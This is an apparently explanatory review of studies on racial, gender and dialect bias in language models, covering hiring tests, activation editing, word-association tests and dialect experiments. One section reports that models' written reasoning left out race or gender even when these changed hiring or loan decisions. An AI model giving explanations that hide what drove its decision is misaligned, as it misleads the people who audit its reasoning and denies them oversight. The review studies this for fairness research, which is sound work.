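GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points with the same text. Gender gaps favored women and were generally smaller. Even with the instruction not to favor disadvantaged groups, Gemini selected Black candidates for interviews at a rate 10.8 points higher than White candidates.

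Part of the increase may come from a stricter hiring standard. Mistral's interview rate fell from 87% with the simple prompts to 40% with Meta's details, which left more room for a preference to change decisions. On the log-odds scale that Tamkin and colleagues used, Mistral's racial gap grew from about 0.17 to 0.49. At the lower interview rate, a gap of 0.17 would be about 4 percentage points, so the stricter standard explains roughly a third of the 11.6 points and a stronger preference explains the rest.

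Diversity statements don't seem to be the main cause of the gaps. Karvonen and Marks deleted the part of Meta's text about diversity and still found gaps of similar size in the three commercial models. But the remaining text wasn't entirely neutral, since it included principles such as "Serve everyone". Texts from General Motors and Palantir, which both mention inclusion or varied backgrounds, also produced gaps in the same direction.

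Naming the employer is probably not enough to cause the gap either. Gao and colleagues' prompts gave a real firm, job title and location, but the newer models' racial gaps reached only about 3 points, and they detected none in GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026. The prompts used short profiles instead of full résumés and included no text about company culture.

Vohra and Ravikiran's null result for hiring held for each of their models separately. One of these, Sonnet 5, classified only 10% of single applications as fairness tests, so recognizing the test probably doesn't explain why it treated applicants equally. Neither study repeats the Meta test, so it is unclear whether company details would still produce a gap in current models. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that the Meta test lacks a detailed job description. A list of required skills would give a model more to judge by and might reduce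 the gap.

When the commercial models wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, the gap with Meta's text mostly disappeared. The paper's figures for GPT-4o still average almost 4 points in favor of Black candidates, although the paper describes the result as no measurable bias.

The researchers then added a rule to accept only candidates in the top 10%. With this rule, the racial gap was between 7 and 8 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini, and 4.6 points for GPT-4o. Claude didn't follow the rule closely and still selected more than 60% of the candidates for interviews.

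### Reasons that leave out race and gender

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' chain of thought, the reasoning written before an answer, for words about race and gender, and also had GPT-4o review it. In the conditions with a significant gap, they found no case in which race or gender appeared as a reason, so an employer might not catch bias by reading this text.

They looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which can write much longer reasoning. In one setting, its interview rates were 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black candidates than for White candidates, and for women than for men. Its decision on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's identity, with no mention of this in the reasoning. For example, Claude accepted the résumé of a military technology specialist named Tamika Williams, calling the skills transferable to private industry. It rejected the same résumé under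 the name Todd Baker, partly because the experience was mostly in government and the military.

A harmless rewording might also have changed a single decision like this one, so the overall gap is much stronger evidence of hidden bias.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, turned this kind of check into an automated search:

1. A language model reads a few applications and suggests features that could affect the decision, such as gender or fluency in Spanish.
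2. It writes two versions of each application, one with the feature and one without it or with its opposite.
3. The model under test decides on both versions and explains its decisions.
4. The feature counts as an "unverbalized bias" if it significantly shifts the decisions but the model cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

On the résumés from the earlier study, five of seven models favored women without citing gender, and five favored Black-sounding names without citing race, with gaps of about 3 to 5 points. In loan decisions, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

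Some models do mention these features. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related feature in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Grok described one applicant as probably belonging to an underrepresented minority "based on name". In some tests, other models also cited race or gender often enough that the search excluded those features. Some of these exclusions may be mistakes, because the program that checks the reasoning sometimes counts a passing mention as a reason. Reading the reasoning can expose bias in some models, but an explanation that doesn't mention race is poor evidence that race had no effect.

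### College names in place of personal names

Many employers remove names from résumés to prevent discrimination. To test whether this is enough, Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership in a college's "Alumni Tech Network". They used two historically Black institutions, Howard University in Washington and Morehouse College in Atlanta, and two mostly White ones in the same cities, Georgetown University and Emory University.

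When the prompt included Meta's details, the four open-weight models favored graduates of the historically Black colleges by 2 to 8 points on average. The researchers acknowledge that a college also signals prestige, region and academic focus. Pairing colleges by city reduces regional differences, but the models may associate the four colleges with different strengths in technology. Morehouse is a men's college, which should have hurt its graduates if the models favored women.

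The internal edit is the best evidence that race was responsible for the college gap. The researchers built the edit from scenarios unrelated to these colleges, and it reduced the gap to about 2 points or less in every model. This evidence is good but not conclusive, because the edit could also have removed something correlated with race, such as social class. An edit of the same size in an unrelated direction would have been a useful control.

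*Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) also tests anonymized résumés, with 18 models and cues specific to Singapore. Languages helped the models infer ethnicity, while hobbies and activities helped them infer gender. Résumés that suggested Chinese or White men did better than those that suggested Malay or Indian women, so the preference for women and minorities in the American tests doesn't hold everywhere. Asking for a rationale did not reliably reduce the bias and sometimes increased it.

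### Moving activations to a midpoint

Affine concept editing resets the part of a model's activations that differs between two groups to a neutral value. Karvonen and Marks took the method from Marshall and colleagues (2025). For race, it works as follows at each layer:

1. Run the model on a separate set of scenarios, here those of Tamkin and colleagues, with White and Black people in them. Average the activations over all tokens for each group. Call the averages $r_W$ and $r_B$.
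2. Subtract one average from the other and divide each coordinate by its standard deviation $\sigma$, so that coordinates that vary a lot anyway count for less. A tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Rescale the result to length 1 to get the direction $u$:

$$\tilde{u} = \frac{r_W - r_B}{\sigma + \epsilon}, \qquad u = \frac{\tilde{u}}{\lVert \tilde{u} \rVert}$$

3. Find how far each average extends along $u$. This distance is its projection, written $\langle r, u \rangle$. The midpoint between the two projections is the neutral value:

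$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\langle r_W, u \rangle + \langle r_B, u \rangle\right)$$

4. When the model reads a résumé, shift each activation $v$ along $u$ until its projection equals $b$:

$$v' = v - \left(\langle v, u \rangle - b\right) u$$

The researchers computed a second direction for gender in the same way and applied both shifts at every layer and token, without changing the model's weights.

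Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the averages are $r_W = (4, 3)$ and $r_B = (1, 1)$, and the standard deviations are 1 and 0.5. The difference between the averages is $(3, 2)$. Dividing by the standard deviations gives $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, so $u = (0.6, 0.8)$. The projections of the averages onto $u$ are 4.8 and 1.4, and their midpoint is $b = 3.1$.

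Suppose a résumé with a White name produces the activation $(5, 2)$. Its projection is $5 \times 0.6 + 2 \times 0.8 = 4.6$, which is 1.5 too high. The edit subtracts $1.5u = (0.9, 1.2)$ and leaves $(4.1, 0.8)$. With a Black name, the same résumé produces $(3.8, 0.4)$, whose projection of 2.6 is 0.5 too low. The edit adds $0.5u = (0.3, 0.4)$, which also gives $(4.1, 0.8)$, so the next layer receives the same numbers for both names.

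The two activations end up identical because they differed only along $u$. The edit leaves any difference at right angles to $u$ in place, and the scaling in step 2 will usually leave such a difference even between the group averages. In the example, the averages become $(2.98, 1.64)$ and $(2.02, 2.36)$, which have the same projection but still differ. Some information about race can therefore remain in the activations, and only experiments can show whether it still affects the decision.

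A simpler edit, zero ablation, sets the projection to 0 instead of $b$. In the example, it would move the first activation by 4.6 units instead of 1.5. In early trials, this larger change left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

### What the edit left and what it cost

In the realistic tests, the gaps that remained after the edit were typically under 1 point and always below 2.5. These figures are averages over the four anti-bias instructions, so gaps in opposite directions partly cancel. With one instruction, Gemma-3 12B still favored women by 5.4 points. The résumé sample was also small, so one changed decision could move a gap by almost half a point.

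The researchers used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, to check for damage to general ability. The table also gives the average interview rate with Meta's details.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
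| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The edit lowered MMLU scores only slightly, except in Gemma-3 12B, which also became much more lenient. Its interview rate rose by 13.5 points, to 67%. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't explain a rise this large. Before the edit, Gemma-3 12B interviewed about 48% of White candidates and 59% of Black candidates. Raising White candidates to the Black rate would have increased the average by only about 5 points, and the new rate is higher than either group's old one.

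With simple prompts, the interview rate changed by no more than 1.8 points in any model. But neither the interview rate nor MMLU measures whether the edited models choose better or worse candidates. Testing that would require résumés with a known right answer, such as how well each person later did in the job.

### Race subspaces in smaller models

Nguyen and Tan (2025) had less success with a related method in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They tested two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, on invented college and job applications. Each college application listed a first name, a grade average, and the number of clubs and recommendation letters. Gemma admitted 62% of applicants with White names, 58% with Asian names, 52% with Latino names and 50% with Black names.

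Anti-discrimination instructions failed. To measure disparity, the researchers gave each application a name from each of the four groups, took the standard deviation of the four yes-or-no decisions, averaged over applications and multiplied by 100. This disparity score runs from 0 to 50. Telling Gemma not to discriminate raised it from 13.5 to 19.6 for admissions and from 8.6 to 20.3 for hiring. Other instructions made Gemma reject everyone or LLaMA accept nearly everyone.

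Larger and newer models tend to respond better to fairness instructions. *RupeeBias* (2026) reports that a fairness instruction usually reduced demographic gaps in salary estimates for India, but the effect varied too much between models to be reliable.

Nguyen and Tan then searched Gemma's activations for a race subspace, a set of directions that together carry the applicant's race. They took the activation $H(t)$ for one applicant and replaced the part inside a candidate subspace $R$ with the corresponding part for another applicant, $s$:

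$$H(t)' = P_R^{\perp} H(t) + P_R H(s)$$

Here $P_R$ keeps the part of an activation inside the subspace, and $P_R^{\perp}$ keeps the rest. They adjusted the subspace so that this swap would have the same effect on Gemma's decision as giving the first applicant the second one's name. The best subspace for admissions had 500 of the full activation's 2,048 dimensions and matched that effect 85% of the time.

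Replacing each applicant's race component with the average over all races cut Gemma's disparity score by 57% for admissions and 38% for hiring. The same change cut LLaMA's score by a third for admissions but raised it for hiring. Removing a random subspace of the same size made Gemma reject everyone, so its improvement depended on which part of the activation was edited and how.

The next table shows what happened when they used the admissions subspace in other settings.

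| Setting | Disparity before | Disparity after | Change in acceptance rate, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, as in training | 13.5 | 5.8 | +5.0 |
| Hiring | 7.3 | 2.7 | +4.3 |
| Admissions, in a bulleted list | 9.5 | 3.1 | −37.2 |
| Admissions, with race stated | 22.3 | 4.8 | +20.5 |

The subspace transferred well from admissions to hiring. In the bulleted list, disparity fell only because Gemma rejected almost everyone. When the prompt stated race, averaging the entire activation worked about as well as averaging the race subspace, so the result doesn't show that the subspace captured race. Stating race also reversed the original bias. Gemma admitted only 19% of White applicants, compared with 57% to 71% of applicants in the other groups.

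Karvonen and Marks knew of this problem, so they built their directions from short scenarios and then tested them on full résumés. Their edit still worked, even though this is a bigger change of format than turning a paragraph into a list. Their models were several times larger than Nguyen and Tan's. They also shifted one direction per characteristic at every layer and token, while Nguyen and Tan changed hundreds of dimensions at one layer and only at the last token. Any of these differences could explain the better transfer, but no experiment has yet tested them separately.

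### Removing individual neurons

In *Fairness Pruning*, Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026) tried a cruder edit on three models with up to 3 billion parameters. They ran the models on paired sentences such as "The Christian was applying for the job" and "The Muslim was applying for the job". For each neuron (a single unit in a layer), they measured how much its average activation differed between the two versions. They then switched off the neurons with the largest differences by setting their weights to zero.

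They measured the effect with BBQ, where positive scores mean that the answers lean toward stereotypes. The scores for religion were:

| Model | Neurons removed | Ambiguous questions | Questions with a clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40 | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20 | 1.5 | −1.7 |

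Removing five neurons from the smaller model lowered one score and raised the other, while removing 40 raised both, probably because the method ignores the sign of each difference. A neuron that pushes toward a stereotype gets the same score as one that pushes against it with equal strength, so the edit may remove both. Affine concept editing keeps the sign, because $u$ points from one group's average to the other's.

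The smaller model kept an average of 99.49% of its scores on general tests after the edit. Martra and colleagues conclude that bias and general ability depend on largely separate circuits. But the edit removed at most 40 of 131,072 neurons. Removing 40 random neurons might have done as little damage, and the researchers don't report that comparison.

### Fine-tuning and access to the weights

Karvonen and Marks argue that an internal edit is more reliable than prompting, but they don't compare it with fine-tuning on the same data. The scenarios they used to find their directions may be poor training data for fine-tuning, because models already show little bias on them when the prompt forbids it, which leaves few mistakes to correct. A better comparison would be to fine-tune a model on résumés paired with some companies' texts, then test both methods on other companies.

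Edits to a model's activations can be compared with fine-tuning. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), which concerns bias against a dialect, includes a fine-tuned baseline alongside such an edit.

The edit also requires access to a model's internal computations, which the developers of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini don't give their customers. Karvonen and Marks could measure the bias of these models but not edit them. To use the method, an employer has to run an open-weight model or persuade a developer to apply it. The published version covers only two racial groups and two genders, and adding more groups would probably require a subspace instead of a single direction.

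Even a perfect edit would suit only tasks where a person's demographic group should not affect the answer, which rules out some medical questions. For some biases in word association, researchers have instead proposed making the model more aware of race.

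## Dialect and word association in models trained to avoid stereotypes

Aligned models rarely agree with an openly racist or sexist statement. Psychologists have long known that people who reject stereotypes in surveys can still act on them, so researchers have adapted two of their indirect methods to language models. One compares a model's judgments of the same statement in two dialects. The other records which words a model pairs with which group.

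Researchers call the results of both methods implicit or covert bias, but the two methods use different prompts. In the dialect experiments, researchers ask the model directly what the speaker is like, without mentioning race. In the word tests, they often name the group, for example with the words "black" and "white", but disguise the question as a word game. Alignment training could therefore fail in the dialect experiments because the model may not connect the dialect with race, and in the word tests because it may not treat the game as a question about people.

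### The same statement in two dialects

In the matched-guise technique from sociolinguistics, people listen to recordings in two languages or dialects and judge each speaker's character. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) replaced the recordings with tweets in African American English (AAE), a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans, and Standardized American English (SAE). One AAE tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its SAE version has "I am" instead of "I be".

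The procedure has three steps:

1. Take 2,019 tweets in AAE and a translation of each into SAE.
2. Put each text into a prompt such as "A person who says ... tends to be".
3. Record the probability of each adjective $x$ as the next word, and compare the two versions.

If $a_i$ and $s_i$ are the AAE and SAE versions of tweet $i$, the association score is

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{P(x \mid a_i)}{P(x \mid s_i)}$$

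A positive score means the model associates the adjective more with AAE. If "lazy" were twice as likely after the AAE version of every tweet, its score would be log 2, or about 0.69.

The researchers also ran an unmatched version, which used separate tweets typical of African American and White writers. They tested twelve models from the GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been aligned with human feedback.

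### Adjectives, jobs and verdicts

In a series of studies that began in 1933, Americans picked the five adjectives that best described various ethnic groups. Hofmann and colleagues scored the models on 37 adjectives from those studies.

| Who or what was judged | Five strongest associations |
|---|---|
| African Americans, by people in 1933 | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid |
| African Americans, by people in 2012 | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive |
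| Writers of AAE, by GPT-3.5 | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| Writers of AAE, by GPT-4 | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |
| Black people, by GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |

They conclude that the models' stereotypes about AAE speakers are more negative than any that experiments have recorded in people. The comparison is inexact because people chose the words that best described a group, while the association score picks the words whose probability rises most when the dialect changes. "Dirty" could therefore rank first even if the model almost never describes anyone that way.

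The shifts in probability are also modest. Hofmann and colleagues measure stereotype strength as the average score of the 1933 stereotypes minus the average score of the other adjectives. This difference was 0.187 for GPT-3.5, so switching to AAE made the stereotypical words about a fifth more likely relative to the other adjectives.

When tested with the same method on 84 occupations, the models associated AAE most strongly with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and least with psychologist, professor and economist. Jobs more strongly associated with AAE tended to have lower prestige, and the association accounted for 19% of the variation in prestige. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), a longer preprint of the study, gives separate results for each model. For GPT-3.5, the association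 accounted for only 2% of the variation and was not statistically significant, and the researchers could not run this analysis on GPT-4. The finding about prestige therefore rests on older models without alignment training.

The evidence from verdicts includes both aligned models. In one prompt, a man is accused of an unspecified crime, the text of a tweet follows as his statement, and the prompt ends "He should be". The researchers compared the probabilities of "convicted" and "acquitted", after the kind of calibration that Zhao and colleagues introduced. In another prompt, the man has committed first-degree murder, and the choice is between life and death. The rates of harsh verdicts were:

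| Model | Convicted, AAE | Convicted, SAE | Death sentence, AAE | Death sentence, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | 55.8% | 56.0% | 45.7% | 35.6% |
| RoBERTa, larger version | 63.3% | 44.2% | 42.1% | 31.3% |
| T5, largest version | not tested | not tested | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-4 | 49.8% | 35.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% |
| All models tested | 68.7% | 62.1% | 27.7% | 22.8% |

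Two of the smaller models went the other way and chose death more often for speakers of SAE.

These rates don't predict what a model would do with a real case file. The tweets had nothing to do with crime, so the model had no relevant evidence. Hofmann and colleagues designed the test this way to isolate the effect of dialect, and they say they don't support using models for such decisions.

The size of the gap also depends on whether the tweets have the same meaning. With translated pairs, AAE raised the conviction rate by 8.5 points and the rate of death sentences by 3. With unmatched tweets, the conviction rate was 2.7 points higher for AAE and the rate of death sentences was 8.5 points higher. The overall increase of almost 5 points in death sentences therefore partly reflects what people wrote about, not just their dialect.

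### The contrast with named race

Hofmann and colleagues repeated the adjective test with the words "Black" and "White" in place of the tweets. GPT-4's five strongest associations with Black people were all positive, as the last row of the adjective table shows.

A comparison of GPT-3.5 with the original GPT-3 tested whether alignment had produced the contrast between naming race in a prompt and signaling it only through dialect. When the prompt named race, GPT-3's strongest associations with Black people were "aggressive", "loud", "radical", "musical" and "lazy", while GPT-3.5's were "brilliant", "passionate", "musical", "imaginative" and "artistic". Stereotype strength fell from 0.135 to −0.119. When dialect was the only cue, stereotype strength did not change significantly (0.153 in GPT-3 and 0.187 in GPT-3.5).

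Hofmann and colleagues say that human feedback widens the gap between overt and covert prejudice. The gap widened only because the models' associations improved when prompts named a race, and the experiment doesn't show that feedback made dialect prejudice worse. OpenAI also changed the training text between the two models, so feedback may not explain the whole improvement. The researchers suggest that dialect prejudice persists because common feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat speakers of African American English and Standardized American English equally.

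Larger models processed African American English better and showed less prejudice when the prompt named race, but they showed more prejudice when dialect was the only cue.

### Race, class or informal writing

A dialect can suggest poverty, little schooling or a casual attitude as well as race. Hofmann and colleagues tested whether other departures from standard English produce the same stereotypes as AAE. Each row of the table uses its own set of texts, so values are comparable only within a row.

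| Comparison text | Stereotype strength, AAE | Stereotype strength, comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Appalachian English | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| Indian English | 0.029 | 0.006 |
| Southern "fixin to", compared with AAE "finna" | 0.070 | 0.033 |
| SAE with random errors in about a quarter of the words | 0.097 | 0.048 |

AAE had the stronger effect every time, and the effect grew when a sentence contained more features of the dialect. An invented error, "he am going", had no effect. The models predicted the text with random errors much less accurately than AAE, so difficulty with the text can't explain the prejudice.

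Appalachian English and random errors each produced about half the effect of African American English (AAE). Speakers of Appalachian English are mostly White, and people often stereotype them as unintelligent, so part of the effect could come from associations with class or education. Hofmann and colleagues reply that Appalachian English shares features such as "ain't" with AAE, and that random errors sometimes reproduce AAE features, for example by deleting "is". These comparisons used GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, so they don't show what drives the much larger conviction gaps in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

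Informality is also a problem for the translated pairs. The full tweet about bad dreams contains "cus" and "feelin", which become "because" and "feel" in the more formal SAE version. This is less of a problem in the unmatched test, where both sides are ordinary tweets. The models' agreement with the 1933 stereotypes was weaker in that test (0.284, compared with 0.383 for translated pairs) but still well above the 0.162 expected by chance. The unmatched tweets differ in topic, which the translated pairs hold constant. Since the prejudice appears in both tests, neither informality nor topic is likely to explain all of it.

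The models' associations with Black people are positive when race is named, so it is also unlikely that the models simply infer that a writer is Black and then apply those associations. They seem to have separate associations with the dialect, which may reflect class as well as race. This distinction matters less to an applicant whose posts a model screens than it does to explaining the effect, because the dialect should not count against the applicant whichever explanation is right.

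### Pairing words with groups

The Implicit Association Test, a standard tool in psychology, has people sort words by pressing one of two keys. It measures how much faster they respond when, for example, a marginalized group shares a key with negative words rather than positive ones. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns the test into a prompt that lists words such as "wedding" and "office" in random order and asks the model to write one of two labels, such as "Julia" or "Ben", after each word.

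Let $a$ and $b$ be the two labels, $A$ the words that a stereotype links with $a$, and $B$ the words it links with $b$. $N(a, A)$ is the number of words from $A$ that the model gives to $a$. The score is

$$\text{bias} = \frac{N(a, A)}{N(a, A) + N(a, B)} + \frac{N(b, B)}{N(b, A) + N(b, B)} - 1$$

The score is 1 if every word is matched according to the stereotype, 0 if there is no pattern, and −1 if every word is matched against it. In one answer, GPT-4 assigned five humanities subjects and two sciences to "girl", and five sciences and two humanities subjects to "boy", for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another, it assigned all eight negative words to "black" and all eight positive words to "white", for a score of 1.

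Bai and colleagues tested eight aligned models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. They found significant bias for 19, and larger models generally had higher bias scores. The strongest racial bias came from the word "black", which the models paired with negative words, guilt and weapons. African and Arab names produced less bias, and Asian and Hispanic names produced none.

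Conventional tests had found almost no bias in GPT-4. It correctly chose "not enough info" for 98% of the ambiguous questions in BBQ, and it treated demographic groups similarly in the 70 yes-or-no decisions from Tamkin and colleagues.

#### From words to decisions

Bai and colleagues also wrote decision tasks to match the word tests. In each task, the model writes short profiles of two people, then assigns one of two options to each. GPT-4 tended to have Ben lead a workshop on management and Julia lead one on weddings. It also tended to recommend a Black candidate for a secretary's job and a White candidate for an executive's. For most of the stereotypes, the decisions disadvantaged marginalized groups, but the bias was weaker than in the word tests, and models refused to make about 20% of the decisions.

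These results seem to conflict with Rozado's finding that models usually favored women for good outcomes, but the tasks differed. Rozado's models chose one of two people for a single opportunity and had documents about both. Bai and colleagues' models had to assign two roles to people who differed only in their stated group, so a stereotype was the easiest way to match them. The bias was smaller when the researchers described one person and asked for a yes or no. GPT-4 approved of a woman studying science 91% of the time and of her studying the humanities every time.

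Scores on the word-association test also predicted the decisions. In a logistic regression, a one-unit increase in the score, from no bias to the maximum, multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7, which would raise a probability of 50% to 73%. But GPT-4 completed both tasks in a single prompt, so its word pairings were already in the text when it made the decision. Part of the correlation may come from the model continuing a pattern it had just written, as it does with few-shot examples. Running the tasks in separate prompts would remove this influence, but the researchers could then no longer match each decision to a particular set of pairings.

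*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* applies the decision test to medicine. In 66.4% of valid decisions, the models assigned the negative option to the marginalized patient and the positive one to the other, compared with the 50% expected without bias. In one case, GPT-4o described a White patient named John as the one who would follow medical advice and a Black patient named Marcus as the one who wouldn't, although the prompt contained no information about either man's behavior.

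### "Black" as a race and as a color

The words "black" and "white" can refer to either race or color. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested whether this ambiguity explains why aligned models reject racial stereotypes but reproduce them in word tests. They compared the base and aligned versions of Meta's Llama 3 70B. Because both versions had the same initial training, this comparison isolates the effect of alignment better than the one between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

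The direct prompts asked how much the model agreed that, for example, black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". The indirect prompts asked the model to pair the words itself. In the pairing tests, 50% means no bias.

| Test | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a stated stereotype | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Paired "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Alignment reduced agreement with stereotypes but made the pairings more one-sided. Better instruction-following may partly explain both changes. The base model's 49.6% agreement is weak evidence of a belief, and its less consistent pairings may be partly noise.

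Two changes to the prompt suggest that the meaning of "black" matters more. When Sun and colleagues added a hint that the words were colors, the aligned model's rate stayed about the same, at 93.6%. When they replaced the words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the rate fell to 38.5%. A rate of 50% is neutral, so the model gave negative words to the White names more often than to the Black ones.

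#### Reading the model's interpretation

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another to find out what information they carry. Sun and colleagues used it on the smaller Llama 3 8B:

1. Run the model on a word-pairing prompt and save the activations for "black" and "white" at each layer.
2. Give the model a second prompt, which asks whether a placeholder word refers to race or color.
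3. Replace the placeholder's activations with the saved ones and measure how the probabilities of "race" and "color" change.

They subtracted the change for "race" from the change for "color" and averaged over layers. A positive score means that the saved activations made "color" the more likely answer:

$$r_{\text{blind}} = \Delta P_{\text{color}} - \Delta P_{\text{race}}$$

In the aligned model, "black" and "white" scored 0.188, almost the same as when the prompt stated that they were colors (0.189). Racial names scored −0.345. In the base model, all three scores were close to zero. Sun and colleagues also had models describe their own activations in words. The aligned model's descriptions mentioned race 74.4% less often than the base model's.

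Researchers have proposed that alignment training makes a model cautious when it represents a topic as racial. In a word game about "black" and "white", they suggest, the model represents the words as colors, so it doesn't become cautious.

The patching results fit this account, but the aligned 8B model lacked much of the contrast the account is meant to explain. It agreed with stated stereotypes 61.1% of the time, compared with 8.1% for the 70B model, so it evidently had less caution to activate even when asked directly.

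#### Adding race to the activations

If the biased pairings occur because the model represents "black" as a color, making it represent the word as a race should reduce them. Sun and colleagues saved the activations for "black" and "white" from the prompt "Race: black and white", then inserted them while the 8B model did the word test. This lowered the rate of biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2% overall, and from 90% to 57.5% for weapons. Inserting the activations worked best in the early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18.

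They also fine-tuned the model on 431 examples that treated ambiguous uses of "black" and "white" as references to race. When they fine-tuned only the first 20 layers, biased pairings fell to 42.3%, and agreement with stated stereotypes fell from 61.1% to 11.5%. Fine-tuning all layers reduced agreement to 0.5%, but that version failed to give a clear answer on BBQ questions 16.8% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the early-layer version.

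Inserting race-related activations is the opposite of the edit by Karvonen and Marks, which removes a racial direction. Both can reduce bias because the tasks differ. A Black name on a résumé already leads the model to represent race, which then affects its decision, while on the word test the model apparently gives biased answers when it doesn't represent race.

Fine-tuning may have taught the model to be careful about fairness rather than to read "black" as a race, because the training answers described discrimination. For example, they stated that corporate bias affects Black and White employees differently. Fine-tuning on neutral racial statements, such as census facts, would help distinguish these explanations. Similarly, inserting activations from an unrelated phrase would show how much of the 26-point reduction came from disrupting the original associations.

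### What a word test about "black" measures

If an aligned model reads "black" as a color, pairing it with "agony" may have more to do with darkness and mourning than with people, and pairing it with "revolver" may reflect the color of many guns. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that models associate the color black with negative ideas but don't know where the association comes from.

They still call the pairings racial bias because they count any association that a reader could plausibly interpret as racial. This standard is reasonable for text that people will read, since a user who sees "guilty" next to "black" may take offense or absorb the association, whatever the model's activations represent.

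Word association is a poor standard for predicting how a model will treat Black people. The 91.4% rate suggests severe prejudice against them, while the 38.5% rate for names suggests a mild preference in their favor. Lenders and hospitals will usually give a model names and records, so the test with names is more relevant to them. Even that test measures only word pairings, and it can't replace a paired test of the actual decision.

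The objection doesn't apply to every result from Bai and colleagues. The names "Julia" and "Ben" are not ambiguous in this way, yet the models linked women with the home and the humanities. Some of the decision prompts also described Black and White people, which rules out reading the words as colors. The objection also doesn't apply to the dialect experiments by Hofmann and colleagues, whose AAE prompts never used "black" as a label.

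### German dialects, named and written

Researchers can use German dialects to study dialect prejudice without involving race or an ambiguous word. For *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) took 50 Wikipedia articles in each of seven dialects, including Bavarian, Alemannic and Low German. GPT-4o translated them into standard German, and a native speaker corrected the translations. Ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, then compared a dialect writer with a standard-German writer.

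The researchers adapted both of Bai and colleagues' tests. In the word test, the model assigned adjectives such as "scholarly" and "illiterate" to the two writers. In the decision test, it wrote a profile of each writer and then, for example, sent one to a careers stall for psychiatrists and the other to a stall for farmworkers. Scores on both tests ran from −1 to 1.

GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 on the education and job decisions when given the dialect text, meaning that about 95% of its decisions followed the stereotype. It scored the maximum of 1.0 for education in the word test. Across all models and traits, 117 of 120 decision results showed significant bias. The larger model in a family was more biased than the smaller one in all 22 significant comparisons of decisions based on dialect text.

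When a model chooses between two nearly equal people, a slight association can decide every case, so these scores measure how consistently the model leans one way, not how strongly. Some of the inferences are also easier to defend than others. Dialect speakers in Germany are more likely to live in rural areas, so it may be fair to guess that a dialect writer wants a house near open fields, but it is much harder to justify calling the same writer careless.

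When Bui and colleagues altered about half of the words in the standard text, the models were less biased against its writer than against the dialect writer on every trait except friendliness, so random errors did not explain the results. Models can therefore penalize a dialect that has no connection with race. This doesn't contradict Hofmann and colleagues' finding that Indian English had little effect, because they looked only for stereotypes about African Americans. Their test would have missed any different stereotypes that models might hold about speakers of Indian English.

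Bui and colleagues also replaced the texts with a description such as "Writes in Alemannic German dialect". Naming the dialect usually made the bias worse, whereas naming the racial group had made GPT-4's associations positive. It produced the higher bias score in 88% of the significant comparisons of decisions and 70% of those in the word test.

The researchers point out that safety work has concentrated on racism and sexism and largely overlooked dialect. If that is why explicit cues are safer than dialect, they are safer only for groups that alignment training has covered, and a developer can't assume that a model will be fair to a group just because the prompt names it.

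### Counting the reasoning

Bai and colleagues' test records which answers a model gives, while the human test measures how long people take to respond. Reasoning models allow a closer comparison, because the number of tokens they write before answering is a rough measure of effort. Lee (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, counted these tokens and found that the models generally used more on pairings that went against a common association than on pairings that fit it.

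Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the reverse on the tests of race and gender, using more tokens when the pairing fit the stereotype. Lee links this to safety mechanisms that make the model reason longer about sensitive subjects. Token use can therefore rise either because a pairing is unfamiliar or because the model has recognized a stereotype, and only the content of the reasoning can show which. The final answer could also be the same for every group even when token use differs.

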